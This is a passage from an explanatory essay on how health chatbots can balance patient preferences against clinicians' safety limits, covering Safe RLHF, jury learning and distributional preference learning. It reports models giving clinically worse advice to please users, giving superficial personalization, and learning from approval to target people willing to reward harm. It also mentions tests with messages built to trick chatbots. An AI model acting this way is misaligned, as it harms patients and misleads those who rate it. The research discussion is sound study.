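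In training, the limit on harm becomes a penalty whose weight can be adjusted until the model stays within the limit. Patients could supply the first set of judgments and clinicians the second. The developer needs both kinds of rating for a wide range of answers and pays for two models instead of one.

However, a limit on the average harm score doesn't protect every patient. Suppose clinicians give the warm answer a harm score of 1 and the cooler one 0, and the developer limits the average to 0.1. If every message were about insulin, the model could still give the warm answer 10% of the time, and training on patients' ratings would push it to do so. In practice, insulin might come up in one message out of 20, with no risk in the others. The average would then be only 0.05 even if every woman who asked about insulin received the warm answer, so the limit would have no effect.

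A model trained with Safe RLHF may exceed even the limit on average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within this limit, and proposes a method that meets it with high statistical confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that limits both the average harm and how harm is distributed across answers.

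For a health chatbot, a developer could apply the limit to each answer and reject any whose predicted harm is too high. But if the warm and cooler answers were the only ones available, clinicians would make the whole decision. Patients gain a choice when the model also writes safe answers that differ in manner, such as one that takes the fear of needles seriously without calling the doctor lazy. The arrangement therefore depends on having enough safe answers to choose from, as well as on the raters.

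The main objection is that somebody must choose which clinician's limit applies. If the limit came from the strictest psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues, who wanted answers to include an explicit reminder about AI, patients would have little choice left. The researchers argue that such choices also affect people unequally. A chatbot that is quick to refer users elsewhere may fail those who can't get other care, while one that is slow to refer them may fail someone in acute crisis.

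A narrow written limit reduces this problem. A rule such as "Do not advise doubling a missed dose of warfarin" still lets patients influence much of the rest of an answer, whereas clinicians could use "respond appropriately" to overrule them on almost anything. Patients could also help decide what counts as harm, since a reply that makes a suicidal person close the chat can be dangerous too.

### Juries and the spread of opinion

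*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for classifying toxic comments in which developers decide openly how much influence each group has. The system learns to predict how each person who labelled the data would judge a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with certain backgrounds, and the system repeatedly draws people who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, their choice of members changed 14% of the classifications.

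For the insulin message, a developer could give eight seats to patients and four to clinicians. If 80% of patients and 20% of clinicians again preferred the warm answer, it would get 7.2 of the 12 votes on average. Six seats each would produce a tie, and with five patients and seven clinicians the cooler answer would lead. The system can report the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision, which here is moving three seats from patients to clinicians. Unlike in pooling, hiring more patients to rate answers wouldn't increase patients' share of the vote.

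The jury's makeup can also change with the subject. Clinicians might hold most of the seats when the question is about doses, and patients might hold most when it is about how to tell a child about a diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they rate anything. A developer could then give seats both to psychiatrists who put safety first and to psychiatrists who care most about whether the person stays in the conversation, instead of averaging the two views.

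The jurors' ratings are only predictions, and those predicted for a patient may be wrong when the illness is unfamiliar. The system needs several ratings from each person and a record of the characteristics used to select jurors, which for patients means keeping health information. A jury can still outvote the one clinician who noticed a danger, so it is better suited to judging manner and values than safety.

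Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which keeps warnings from a minority of raters even when the developer doesn't know who gave them. The model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single reward. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or that something relevant is missing from the data. The developer can then train the chatbot on a score near the bottom of the range.

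Suppose patients would score the warm answer 5 and the cooler one 3, while clinicians would score them 1 and 4. With nine patients to each clinician, the warm answer averages 4.6 and the cooler one 3.1. But the lowest tenth of scores is 1 for the warm answer and 3 for the cooler one, so a cautious developer would choose the cooler answer even though patients outnumber clinicians.

The researchers tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, using messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. One version of their method, which used the bottom 1% of the range, made that mistake 13.4% of the time. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

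This caution gives every minority a near-veto, whether or not it has a good reason. The psychiatrist who wanted a reminder about AI in every answer would pull down most scores, and so would a few patients who dislike any mention of death. The chatbot would probably end up offending nobody and saying little. As Gordon and colleagues point out about similar methods, a developer who knows how many people disagree still doesn't know who they are or why they disagree. A low score would be more useful for flagging an answer for human review than for judging it.

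### Adapting to the person who asks

A developer might hope to avoid choosing between groups of raters by letting each user's values shape the answer. If the woman says she drives a delivery van, the chatbot can explain how to prevent low blood sugar while driving. That serves her better than any answer based on an average of other patients' preferences.

Models don't yet reliably adapt their recommendations to a patient's values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on 22 cases, drawn from clinical notes, in which the right treatment depends on what the patient wants. The models acknowledged the patient's stated values every time. But on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment should be, their recommendations moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, and not always in the direction the values implied. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each scored 0.75 for moving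 in the right direction, where 1 is perfect. A rater who reads "since avoiding injections matters to you" may credit the model with personalizing its advice when the recommendation has barely changed.

Models can also adapt too readily to what users want. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested advice to parents, pet owners and people looking after older adults. When users said they wanted a clinically worse option, the models switched from recommending appropriate care to inappropriate care much more often than in neutral conversations, although the facts about the patient were the same. They did so even in cases they had first answered correctly, and the failures accumulated as the conversations went on. Users' stated preferences had a larger effect than their style of communication.

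These results are compatible, because a value is different from a request. A patient who says "I dread needles" is telling the chatbot what an answer should address, while one who says "tell me it's fine to wait" is asking for a particular conclusion. Training on each user's approval could easily confuse the two, and Williams and colleagues' simulations showed how it can teach a model to single out the people most willing to reward harm. Adapting to individuals also requires the chatbot to collect and keep more personal information. Someone still has to decide how far that adaptation may go, which again means choosing between clinicians' limits and patients' preferences.

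When a caregiver is typing, a model that adapts to its user may serve the caregiver rather than the patient. The models in the caregiving study seldom asked what the patient wanted. If the woman's husband writes that he would rather not deal with injections at home, a chatbot that adapts to him will give more weight to his convenience than to her health, and he will mark the answer as a success by giving it a thumbs-up.
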